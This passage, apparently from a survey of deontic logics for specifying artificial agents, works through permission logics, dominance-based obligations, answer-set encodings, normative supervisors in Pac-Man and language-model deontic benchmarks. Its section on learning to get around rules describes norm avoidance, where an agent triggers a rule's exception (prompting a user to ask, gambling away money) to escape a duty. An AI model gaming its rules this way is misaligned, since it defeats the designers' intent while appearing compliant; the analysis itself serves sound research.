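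The designer can fix this with one more allowance, "the robot may wait". The next table is not in the paper, but its definitions give these results if the list is complete and every combination of light, vehicle and crossing is possible:

| Situation | Permitted under the two rules | Permitted if "the robot may wait" is added |
|---|---|---|
| Red | cross or wait | wait |
| Orange, vehicle from the right | cross or wait | wait |
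| Orange, no vehicle | cross | cross or wait |
| Green, no vehicle | cross | cross or wait |
| Green, vehicle from the right | cross | cross or wait |

When the light is red, waiting satisfies all three allowances and crossing satisfies only two, so waiting is better. When the light is green, crossing satisfies the green rule and waiting satisfies the new rule, so neither is better and the robot may do either.

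The middle column also shows how a permission can become an obligation. Under the two original rules, it follows that the robot may cross on green but not that it may wait, so it defeasibly ought to cross. In an abstract example from Ciabattoni and colleagues, a list that allows only p makes p obligatory, and adding an allowance for "not p" removes the obligation. A designer who wants an action to be optional therefore has to list permission to omit it as well.

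### Crossing in front of a vehicle

In the last row of the table, the robot may cross on green with a vehicle approaching from the right, and adding the permission to wait doesn't change this. The reason is a law of the logic, numbered (6) in the paper: if p is explicitly allowed and is possible together with some condition, then p is implicitly permitted given that condition. Applied to the robot, it works as follows:

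1. The green rule is on the list. Suppose the robot is able to cross on green while a vehicle approaches from the right.
2. This crossing satisfies the green rule, so the rule is possible together with the condition "green, with a vehicle from the right".
3. By the law, some best state that meets the condition satisfies the green rule.
4. The light is green in that state, so the robot crosses in it. Crossing is therefore permitted.

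An allowance to cross with the condition "green" always yields a permission when we add further conditions to "green", provided the crossing is still possible. The paper's warning that an allowance doesn't always yield a permission under another condition applies when that condition replaces "green".

In ordinary traffic this may be what the designer wants, because vehicles on the other road should stop at their own red light, but the permission is dangerous if one of them doesn't. The argument works whatever else is on the list, so adding another allowance can't withdraw the permission, and the designer has to change the green rule itself. Deleting it is enough in this case, since the clear-road rule already covers a green light with no vehicle coming. In general, the designer has to anticipate each dangerous circumstance and write it into every allowance it affects.

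Allowances can also combine harmfully. Suppose the care robot has two drugs that are helpful alone but harmful together. If its list contains "give the first drug" and "give the second drug", a state in which it gives both satisfies both allowances, and so does every better state. The robot is therefore permitted to give both whenever it can. The designer should instead write "give the first drug and not the second" and "give the second drug and not the first".

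### Ross's letter and whole courses of action

An explicit allowance to mail a letter is not an explicit allowance to mail or burn it. Ciabattoni and colleagues add that it doesn't even guarantee an implicit permission to mail or burn it, but in their counterexample the letter can't be mailed. When mailing is both explicitly allowed and possible, it is implicitly permitted, and so is "mail or burn".

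Ross's inference also applies to defeasible obligations. Suppose the agent defeasibly ought to mail the letter, so permission to mail it follows from the assumptions but permission not to mail it does not.

1. Mailing implies "mail or burn", so permission to mail or burn also follows.
2. If permission to do neither followed, permission not to mail would follow too, because doing neither implies not mailing. So permission to do neither does not follow.
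3. By definition, the agent defeasibly ought to mail the letter or burn it.

The proof works for any p that implies q, so defeasible obligations obey necessitation in the sense that whatever such a duty logically implies is also a duty. An agent that treats its derived duties as separate tasks is no safer than it would be under SDL.

An agent can protect itself by looking for a permission that covers everything it is about to do. Suppose the designer lists only the allowance "mail the letter". Permission to mail the letter follows, but permission to mail it and start a fire does not. Permission to mail it without starting a fire doesn't follow either, because a longer list might favour fires. If the designer also lists "start no fire", then permission to mail the letter without starting a fire follows, and permission to mail it while starting one still doesn't. The designer therefore has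 to list an allowance for each feature of its conduct that the agent is supposed to check.

### How far should an allowance extend?

People who test AI agents face the same choice in a simpler form. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates language-model agents that use tools such as email and calendars, and checks whether they make unauthorized changes. Its only implicit authorization lets an agent mark an email as read if it also successfully does something else with that email, such as replying to it or archiving it. The task must explicitly authorize every change to calendar entries and support tickets. When a task is ambiguous, an agent that makes a change before asking for clarification commits a violation.

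This is far stricter than a logic in which a permission extends to everything it implies. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* discusses a broader kind of permission, called dynamic permission. An action is dynamically permitted if prohibiting it would block the exercise of an explicit permission. For example, if someone may express herself freely, and a ban on printing certain cartoons would amount to a ban on free expression, she may print the cartoons. Similarly, an explicit permission to rescue a swimmer would extend to taking the only available boat.

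The strict rule seems better for routine office work, since an agent that lacks an authorization can easily ask for it. But an agent that has to ask before taking the boat may be too late.

### Asparagus again

Ciabattoni and colleagues also claim to avoid the asparagus problem, in which a general rule and its exception together imply that there ought to be no asparagus. Their list has two allowances, "don't eat with your fingers" and "if you are eating asparagus, eat with your fingers". They assume that it is possible not to eat with your fingers and that it is possible to eat asparagus with your fingers. It then follows from the definitions that eating with your fingers is defeasibly prohibited, but defeasibly obligatory if you are eating asparagus.

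They also state that permission to eat asparagus follows, and that asparagus is therefore not prohibited. This step appears to be a mistake. Suppose only two dinners are possible, one without asparagus, eaten with cutlery, and one with asparagus, eaten with your fingers. The first satisfies both allowances, while the second satisfies only the one about asparagus. The only best dinner therefore has no asparagus, so permission to eat asparagus doesn't follow.

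Asparagus still isn't prohibited under their assumptions, but only because these don't say that you can have a dinner without asparagus and without using your fingers. Suppose we add this harmless fact:

1. A dinner with cutlery and no asparagus satisfies both allowances, and so does every better dinner.
2. The two allowances together rule out asparagus, so some best dinner has none. Permission to avoid asparagus therefore follows.
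3. Permission to eat asparagus does not follow, as the two dinners showed.
4. Asparagus is defeasibly prohibited.

The absurd conclusion returns because another harmless fact removes the exception. If you are able to eat asparagus with cutlery, then by law (6) the allowance not to use your fingers gives you permission not to use them, so you no longer have a duty to use them.

As in the ranked semantics, the designer can fix this by replacing the general allowance with "if you are not eating asparagus, don't eat with your fingers". Both duties then hold under the right conditions, and asparagus is not prohibited. The logic handles contrary-to-duty cases better. If the designer adds "if you eat with your fingers, wash them", someone who breaks the rule about fingers defeasibly ought to wash them, and the rule they broke still holds.

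### The cost of explicit allowances

A program that reasons with these lists must check whether a formula is valid, meaning true in every model. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete when the list is the same in every state. A program can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, but all known methods can take exponential time. Without explicit allowances, the problem is co-NP-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be easier.

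The difference comes from the size of counterexamples. Without explicit allowances, every formula that isn't valid has a counterexample of polynomial size, because one can turn the ranking into a single line of states and keep only a few. Explicit allowances can force certain states to be incomparable, so they no longer fit on one line. The paper constructs formulas that are true only in models shaped like branching trees, whose number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

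The proof also provides a decision procedure. A model may need to be very wide, but the longest chain of better and better states it needs has at most one more state than the formula has conditional permissions. The question can therefore be translated into a quantified Boolean formula, for which efficient solvers exist, so a robot with a handful of rules should be manageable. If the list could vary between states, so that designers could also write rules about who may grant permissions, the problem would be at least EXPTIME-hard.

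### Permission to ensure and permission to admit

If the robot crosses in front of an approaching vehicle, it will arrive safely if the driver brakes but not otherwise. Shi says that an action ensures an outcome if the outcome occurs whatever the other agents do, and admits of it if the outcome occurs for at least some of their choices. Crossing therefore admits of a safe arrival but doesn't ensure it.

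In Shi's example, a large factory will release a pollutant into a river. A small factory upstream can release up to 60 grams a day of the same pollutant, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams. The large factory ensures that the fish survive if it releases no more than 40 grams. If it releases more than 40 grams but no more than 100, it only admits of their survival, which then depends on how much the small factory releases.

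Suppose the city permits any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". This could mean either of two strong permissions. Someone might also ask whether the factory has a permitted way of keeping the fish alive, which is a question about weak permission. Together with the distinction between ensuring and admitting, this gives four kinds:

| Permission | What it states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
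| Strong, to admit | Every action that admits of the outcome is permitted | The factory may release any amount up to 100 g |
| Strong, to ensure | Every action that ensures the outcome is permitted | The factory may release any amount up to 40 g |
| Weak, to ensure | Some permitted action ensures the outcome | A contract requires at least 30 g, and releasing 35 g keeps the fish alive |
| Weak, to admit | Some permitted action admits of the outcome | A contract requires at least 50 g, and releasing 60 g leaves the fish a chance |

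Shi proves that none of the four can be defined using the other three. If there is only one agent and each action has only one possible result, ensuring and admitting are the same, and only the difference between weak and strong remains. A designer who tests an agent alone in a predictable simulation would therefore not notice that a rule is ambiguous between ensuring and admitting.

None of the four permissions protects the fish by itself. Shi interprets the strong permission to ensure survival as limiting the factory to 40 grams, but the formula means only that amounts up to 40 grams are permitted. It would still be true if the factory were permitted to release any amount. To protect the fish, the city must not permit any action under which they could die. The robot's rule should likewise permit only crossings that rule out a collision. If drivers are unpredictable, the robot will then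 spend a lot of time waiting.

Checking such formulas is fast, with the time required growing in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system. But the permissions cover only single steps. Shi suggests extending them to sequences, because whether a child may eat an ice cream in the afternoon can depend on whether she had one in the morning. Shi also proposes studying how permission relates to responsibility when several agents contribute to an outcome.

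*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) presents a logic for multi-agent systems in which a designer can grant actions to agents and revoke them. In one example, two robots have to move a heavy oxygen tank to a patient named Bob, and the tank moves only if both push it in the same direction. One robot can push only to the left, so they have to take the tank across a warm balcony, where the heat is bad for it. The designer grants this robot the ability to push right and revokes the other's ability to push left until the tank has reached Bob. Then the tank can't reach the balcony before Bob's room, whatever the robots do.

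Revoking the robots' dangerous actions is safer than giving them a permission, because they no longer have to interpret anything. But in this logic every agent must always have at least one available action, so if a revocation would remove all of an agent's actions in some state, the agent keeps them all there. Before revoking a robot's dangerous actions, a designer must therefore make sure that it has a harmless one, such as waiting.

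## How have deontic logics been used to specify artificial agents?

Several research groups have turned deontic logics into software that determines what an agent ought to do. Their systems differ in where the ranking or rules come from, how they compute obligations, whether necessitation holds, and how they performed in tests.

### Obligations from dominance

The philosopher John Horty derives an agent's obligations from the values of its possible futures. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, assesses this account as a logic for machines. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas have also applied it to self-driving cars and to agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning from rewards and punishments. The account works as follows:

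1. The designer gives every possible future a number.
2. Each action leaves several futures open, because other agents are acting too. The program groups these futures by what the others might do.
3. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and the reverse isn't true.
4. The agent ought to ensure p if every undominated action guarantees p.

Suppose that a self-driving car reaches a junction where another driver may or may not give way:

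| Action | The other driver gives way | The other driver doesn't | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Creep forward | 4 | 3 | no |
| Drive through | 10 | –100 | yes |

Waiting dominates creeping forward because it is better in both columns. Neither waiting nor driving through dominates the other, because each is better in one column. These two undominated actions leave four futures open, and p is obligatory exactly when it is true in all four. So although Horty's account compares actions, it is an all-worlds semantics, and its selected set contains every future that an undominated action leaves open. The two-line proof of necessitation applies, so if the car ought to wait, it also ought to wait or mount the pavement.

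In this example the car ought not to creep forward, but it has no duty to wait. Making the crash worse would not change that, because driving through remains undominated as long as it saves any time when the other driver gives way. If the designer lowers the value of that outcome from 10 to 5, waiting dominates and becomes a duty. The car's most important duty depends on the value of a slightly faster trip because dominance ignores both the size of a loss and its probability.

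Conditional obligations depend only on how the futures in which the condition is true compare. If the other driver gives way, the car ought to drive through, and if not, it ought to wait. Both verdicts are sensible, but the car can't use them unless it can predict what the other driver will do. In the ranked semantics, p is always obligatory given p. This definition avoids that oddity because the car's action must guarantee whatever is obligatory, and no action by the car guarantees that the other driver gives way.

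Shea-Blymyer tests the account on the holiday cottage example, where there must be no fence, but any fence must be white. If having no fence has a value of 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7, both duties hold. But in this logic whatever is true in every future is obligatory, so an unavoidable fence is obligatory, which contradicts the duty to have no fence. By the same reasoning, a car whose brakes have failed before a stop sign ought not to stop. Shea-Blymyer concludes that the logic can't properly express duties that an agent is unable to fulfil, although people can reason about them. For example, someone who can't avoid having a fence can still see that it would be better to paint it white.

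### Rules that rank an agent's plans

A designer may find it easier to write rules than to assign a number to every possible future. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande (2020) compute a ranking from such rules. The situation calculus is a formal language for describing what actions change, in which each situation is a sequence of actions. Actions can include details such as "gently", so the language can distinguish closing a door from closing it gently.

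One of their examples is a household robot that ought not to touch a valuable vase, but ought to be gentle if it has to move it. The ranking takes four steps:

1. Only leaving the vase alone satisfies both rules, so leaving it alone gets rank 0, the best.
2. The program sets aside each rule that can apply without any rule being broken. "Don't move the vase" always applies, so the program sets it aside. "If you move it, be gentle" applies only after the first rule has been broken, so it stays.
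3. Moving the vase gently satisfies the remaining rule and gets rank 1.
4. The program then sets that rule aside too, and moving the vase roughly gets rank 2.

Claßen and Delgrande define obligation more strictly than standard deontic logic does. A course of action is obligatory if it covers all of the best situations and no others. It is permitted, in the strong sense, if it covers only best situations. Necessitation therefore fails. Also, if mailing the letter is best, "mail or burn" isn't obligatory, because it covers burning too.

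This definition also removes the useless permissions that the weighted rule gave in the boat case. If taking the boat and rescuing the swimmer is best, that whole course of action is both obligatory and permitted. Leaving the boat isn't permitted, since it never leads to a rescue, and neither is taking the boat by itself, since the agent might then rescue nobody. An agent can therefore act on a permission under this definition without checking anything else.

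The drawback is that an agent has only one duty at a time, although that duty can be described in several ways. If the file-clearing agent ought to back up the files and warn the owners, it has no separate duty to back them up, because "back up" also covers backing up without a warning. If the agent does neither, an auditor can report only one violation.

The method for computing the ranking causes more serious problems. In their version of Chisholm's example, the agent ought to help its neighbours, and ought to tell them first if and only if it is going to help. Telling and then helping has rank 0, any course of action without telling has rank 1, and telling without helping has rank 2. Once the agent has failed to tell its neighbours, helping them therefore ranks no better than staying at home. The agent loses its main duty because the program sets aside the rule about helping along with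 the rule about telling.

The asparagus problem also arises with pizza. If one ought not to eat with one's hands but ought to eat pizza with them, then eating pizza with one's hands has rank 1, and it follows that one ought not to eat pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this problem and attribute it to the ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal, not about duties.

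They also show how to convert the ranks into penalties, so that an ordinary planning program can look for the plan with the lowest total. But adding ranks together gives them a meaning the designer never intended. Moving the vase gently twice gets the same total penalty as moving it roughly once, although the rules only state which is worse.

### Does the Good Samaritan paradox disappear?

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, the 2025 encoding that dismisses Ross's paradox, also claims that the Good Samaritan paradox is no longer a paradox. In this encoding, each set of facts that an answer-set solver finds serves as an alternative, and a duty to do p becomes a constraint that discards every set without p. The constraint only checks that something else has made p true.

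The paradox began with O(robbed ∧ help), from which SDL derives O(robbed). We can apply the encoding's own translation rule to it:

1. O(robbed ∧ help) discards every set in which it is not the case that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him.
2. This amounts to two constraints, one that discards every set without a robbery and one that discards every set without help.
3. The first of these is exactly how the encoding represents O(robbed).

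So the program still contains the unwanted duty. The paper is right that no set can contain the robbery without the help, but the paradox was about whether there ought to be a robbery. If the solver is allowed to assume either that a robbery happens or that it doesn't, the duty forces it to assume that it does.

A second argument leads to the same conclusion. The paper offers a proof that the encoding satisfies SDL's axioms, including the principles that tautologies are obligatory and that O(p → q) and Op together imply Oq. "If Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him, then Smith has been robbed" is a tautology, so it is obligatory. Any encoding that satisfies these axioms must therefore allow the inference from O(robbed ∧ help) to O(robbed).

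The paper also reads the duty as "if Smith has been robbed, then Jones ought to help him". This becomes a constraint that discards only sets with a robbery and no help, so it doesn't require a robbery. The new reading solves the problem, but only because the duty has been reworded, as in the ranked semantics.

A violated duty would leave the solver with no sets, so the encoding adds an escape clause that drops a duty once something violates it. Two kinds of outcome then satisfy all the constraints in the gentle-murder program: Smith doesn't kill Jones, or Smith kills him gently. The program doesn't rank the first above the second. Likewise, the Chisholm program doesn't rank going and telling above staying at home and not telling.

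The rule about eating with one's fingers gets an escape clause of the same form, with asparagus as the condition. This is correct because asparagus is a real exception, and the encoding doesn't imply that there ought to be no asparagus. But the encoding also treats killing gently as an exception, when it is a violation. The ranked semantics makes the opposite mistake and treats exceptions as violations. Neither approach distinguishes exceptions from violations unless the designer marks the difference.

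The escape clauses are useful in practice because a designer can name them. In one example, Jones ought to return a borrowed car by noon but falls ill and returns it at two o'clock. The solver accepts this outcome, lists "failed to return by noon" among the facts and prints a chain of reasons that includes the illness. An auditor could then check whether the excuse was good.

### Pac-Man under supervision

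Hatschka and colleagues had already used weak constraints to handle violations in answer set programming. These constraints penalize a set of facts instead of discarding it. Each has a weight and a level, and the solver minimizes the total penalty at the highest level before it considers the next one down, so more important duties get higher levels. The program also penalizes obligations that no rule calls for, so when an agent has a duty to run, the program doesn't add a separate duty to move, even though the agent will move by running.

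They tested the method on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After eating a large pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one.

The first vegan Pac-Man, tested in 2019, combined two trained models, one for scoring points and one for following the rule against eating ghosts. When the designers gave the second model little weight, Pac-Man ate about two ghosts per game. In 2021, Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori instead added a "normative supervisor" to an agent that had learned only to score points. Before every move, a theorem prover removes the moves that would break a rule. If every move would break a rule, the supervisor chooses the least bad one.

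Hatschka and colleagues replaced the theorem prover with their own program and ran 1,000 games after 250 training games. The table compares the two supervisors:

| Rules | Supervisor | Forbidden ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Games won | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 2021 theorem prover | 43 | 90.7% | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 31 | 91.2% | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | 2021 theorem prover | 10 | 94.0% | 9.8 s |
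| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 1 | 90.6% | 6.5 s |

Both supervisors prevent nearly all violations. The difference between 43 and 31 could be due to chance, but the difference between 10 and 1 probably isn't. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their vegetarian Pac-Man wins fewer games because it avoids eating blue ghosts even when that means losing, which is what a designer who gave that rule priority would want.

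The remaining violations occur because the supervisor looks only one move ahead. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a large pellet from different directions, Pac-Man eats the pellet and then immediately eats the ghost. Pac-Man can also get trapped between two edible ghosts. At that point every move may break a rule, and the supervisor can only limit the damage. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to steer Pac-Man away from the trap several moves earlier.

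The rules also took more work to implement than their wording suggests. Because eating the blue ghost is a result of a move rather than a move itself, the programmers had to implement "Don't eat the blue ghost" by listing the positions from which a move could lead to eating it and forbidding each of those moves. Hatschka and colleagues give the harder example of a duty to keep a child dry. An agent could violate that duty without directly wetting the child, by letting her go outside just before it rains.

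### Learning to follow rules, and to get around them

A supervisor can also take part in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), it punishes the agent for violations while the agent learns to play a "benevolent" version of Pac-Man. The agent learns two objectives, playing well and complying with the rules. The paper reports that the punishments work whatever their size, so the designer would not have to decide how many points a violation is worth.

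That paper also describes a difficulty with exceptions. If a rule against proceeding has an exception for turning right, the program needs a further rule that turning right counts as proceeding. Otherwise it can't connect the exception to the rule. Necessitation extends a prohibition to specific ways of violating it only if someone has specified in the program which actions those are.

The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a more recent system and tests several versions of a simulated taxi. The system's supervisor represents several stakeholders, who may disagree. For each rule, such as a ban on speeding, the supervisor weighs arguments for and against applying the rule in the current situation, and the agent learns from the resulting judgments. Writing these arguments by hand is slow, particularly when one reason suspends a rule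 and another reinstates it, so the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts them automatically.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its rules instead of following them. The thesis compares it to reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The experiments vary, among other things, whether the agent itself or something outside it triggers the condition that suspends a rule, and whether the agent could have reached its goal without breaking any rules.

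Any rule with an exception gives an agent an opportunity to avoid the norm by bringing about the exception. A mail assistant that may open attachments only when the user asks could learn to prompt the user to ask. The answer-set encoding has the same weakness. In one of its examples, a debtor owes ten dollars, but the program drops the duty to pay if he is broke, and the paper suggests that he may have just gambled his money away. An agent that preferred not to pay could therefore gamble away its money to remove the duty.

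The ranked semantics is safer in this respect because it concludes that there ought to be no asparagus. That conclusion is absurd as a rule for hosts, but it would stop an agent from serving asparagus just to be able to eat with its fingers. Writing the exception into the general rule solves the asparagus problem but removes this protection, so the designer then needs another rule about who may bring the exception about.

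### Language models

Language models don't need a designer to translate rules into formulas, but they may draw the wrong conclusions from them. The benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues, which included Ross's inference, covers 11 patterns of reasoning in 640 problems about duties and permissions. Some problems match common sense, some contradict it, and some use invented words. The forty problems on Ross's inference include the step from "you must pay your taxes" to "you must pay your taxes or evade them". The table shows how often each model rejected the inference:

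| Model | No examples in the prompt | One solved example per pattern | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10% | 100% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Phi-4 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 75% |

The second column is weak evidence of understanding because the solved example for this pattern was Ross's own case of mailing or burning a letter. The last column is more informative because the models saw no example. When reasoning step by step, GPT-4o rejected the inference every time, but Llama 3.3 still usually accepted it. The models therefore didn't treat "or" in duties consistently.

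Inconsistency is a bigger concern for a designer than accepting Ross's inference, which is at least defensible. Without examples, GPT-4o always accepted the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", but it accepted the equivalent step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57% of the time. This is partly due to the benchmark's wording, which sometimes expresses permission as "you can choose to". When asked whether a duty to look after your health implies that you can choose to do so, GPT-4o answered no, and most English speakers would probably agree.

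The models did worst on some problems with two premises. For example, they often inferred that Mia has no duty to submit assignments from the premises that all first-year students must submit them and that Mia is not a first-year student. This doesn't follow, since another rule may require her to submit them. An agent that reasoned this way would conclude that it had no duty to do something whenever one particular rule requiring it didn't apply.

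These models are now old, and a newer benchmark tests a more practical skill. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model has to apply long American legal rules to the facts of a case, in areas such as immigration and housing. On the hardest tasks, the best scores in April 2026 were 44.4% on one set of numerical problems and a macro-F1 of 46.6 out of 100 on housing law. Macro-F1 gives each type of answer equal weight. Models released since then may do better.

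Dou and colleagues also let the models translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and run the result, but the translation can introduce new errors. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a study of how modal expressions affect models' moral judgments, notes that ordinary language is hard to turn into deontic logic partly because its meaning depends on context. The tasks in *DeonticBench* don't include the paradoxes, so a high score would not show how a model treats a duty to do one thing or another.

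### Who supplies the ranking?

In all four of the logical systems below, the designer supplies the values or the rules:

| System | What the designer supplies | When p is obligatory | Necessitation | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, in Shea-Blymyer | A value for every future | p holds in every future that an undominated action leaves open | holds | small worked models |
| Claßen and Delgrande | Conditional rules, from which the program ranks sequences of actions | p covers all of the best sequences and no others | fails | worked examples |
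| *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* | Constraints and escape clauses, with no ranking | a constraint discards every outcome without p | holds | the paradoxes and a borrowed car |
| Hatschka and colleagues | Rules with weights and levels | leaving out the duty to do p would cost a penalty | not for derived duties | the paradoxes and Pac-Man |

A designer who forgets a rule gets no warning. In Claßen and Delgrande's system, any action that no rule mentions has rank 0. If the robot's only rules are about the vase, setting fire to the house is ranked among its best actions, and the strong permission covers it. The answer-set encoding also accepts any outcome that no constraint discards. In the logic for the traffic-light robot, by contrast, permission has to follow from what the designer has allowed. A CP-net requires an entry for every sentence on its list, but someone still has to put "fire"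 on the list.

Missing comparisons cause a subtler problem. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their weights and levels make every pair of duties comparable, even if some duties are not. Their method gives the lowest level to duties that don't outrank any others, then works upwards. Suppose that a care robot's designers decide that calling an ambulance outranks giving medicine on time, which outranks tidying the room. They also write a rule to keep the front door locked but never compare it with the others. Because this rule outranks nothing, it gets the same level as tidying. The robot will therefore leave the door unlocked if that's the only way to give the medicine on time, even though the designers never decided that medicine outranks the locked door.

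If strict constraints conflict, an answer-set solver finds no acceptable outcome, so the designer knows that something is wrong. But the solver can't detect a ranking that is consistent but mistaken. In a third version of Pac-Man, the player must never eat the blue ghost, and must stand still for one move after eating any ghost. Hatschka and colleagues gave the first rule the higher level because standing still can let the blue ghost run into Pac-Man. If they had swapped the two levels, the program would still have run without errors, but Pac-Man would have stood still even when that meant eating the blue ghost.
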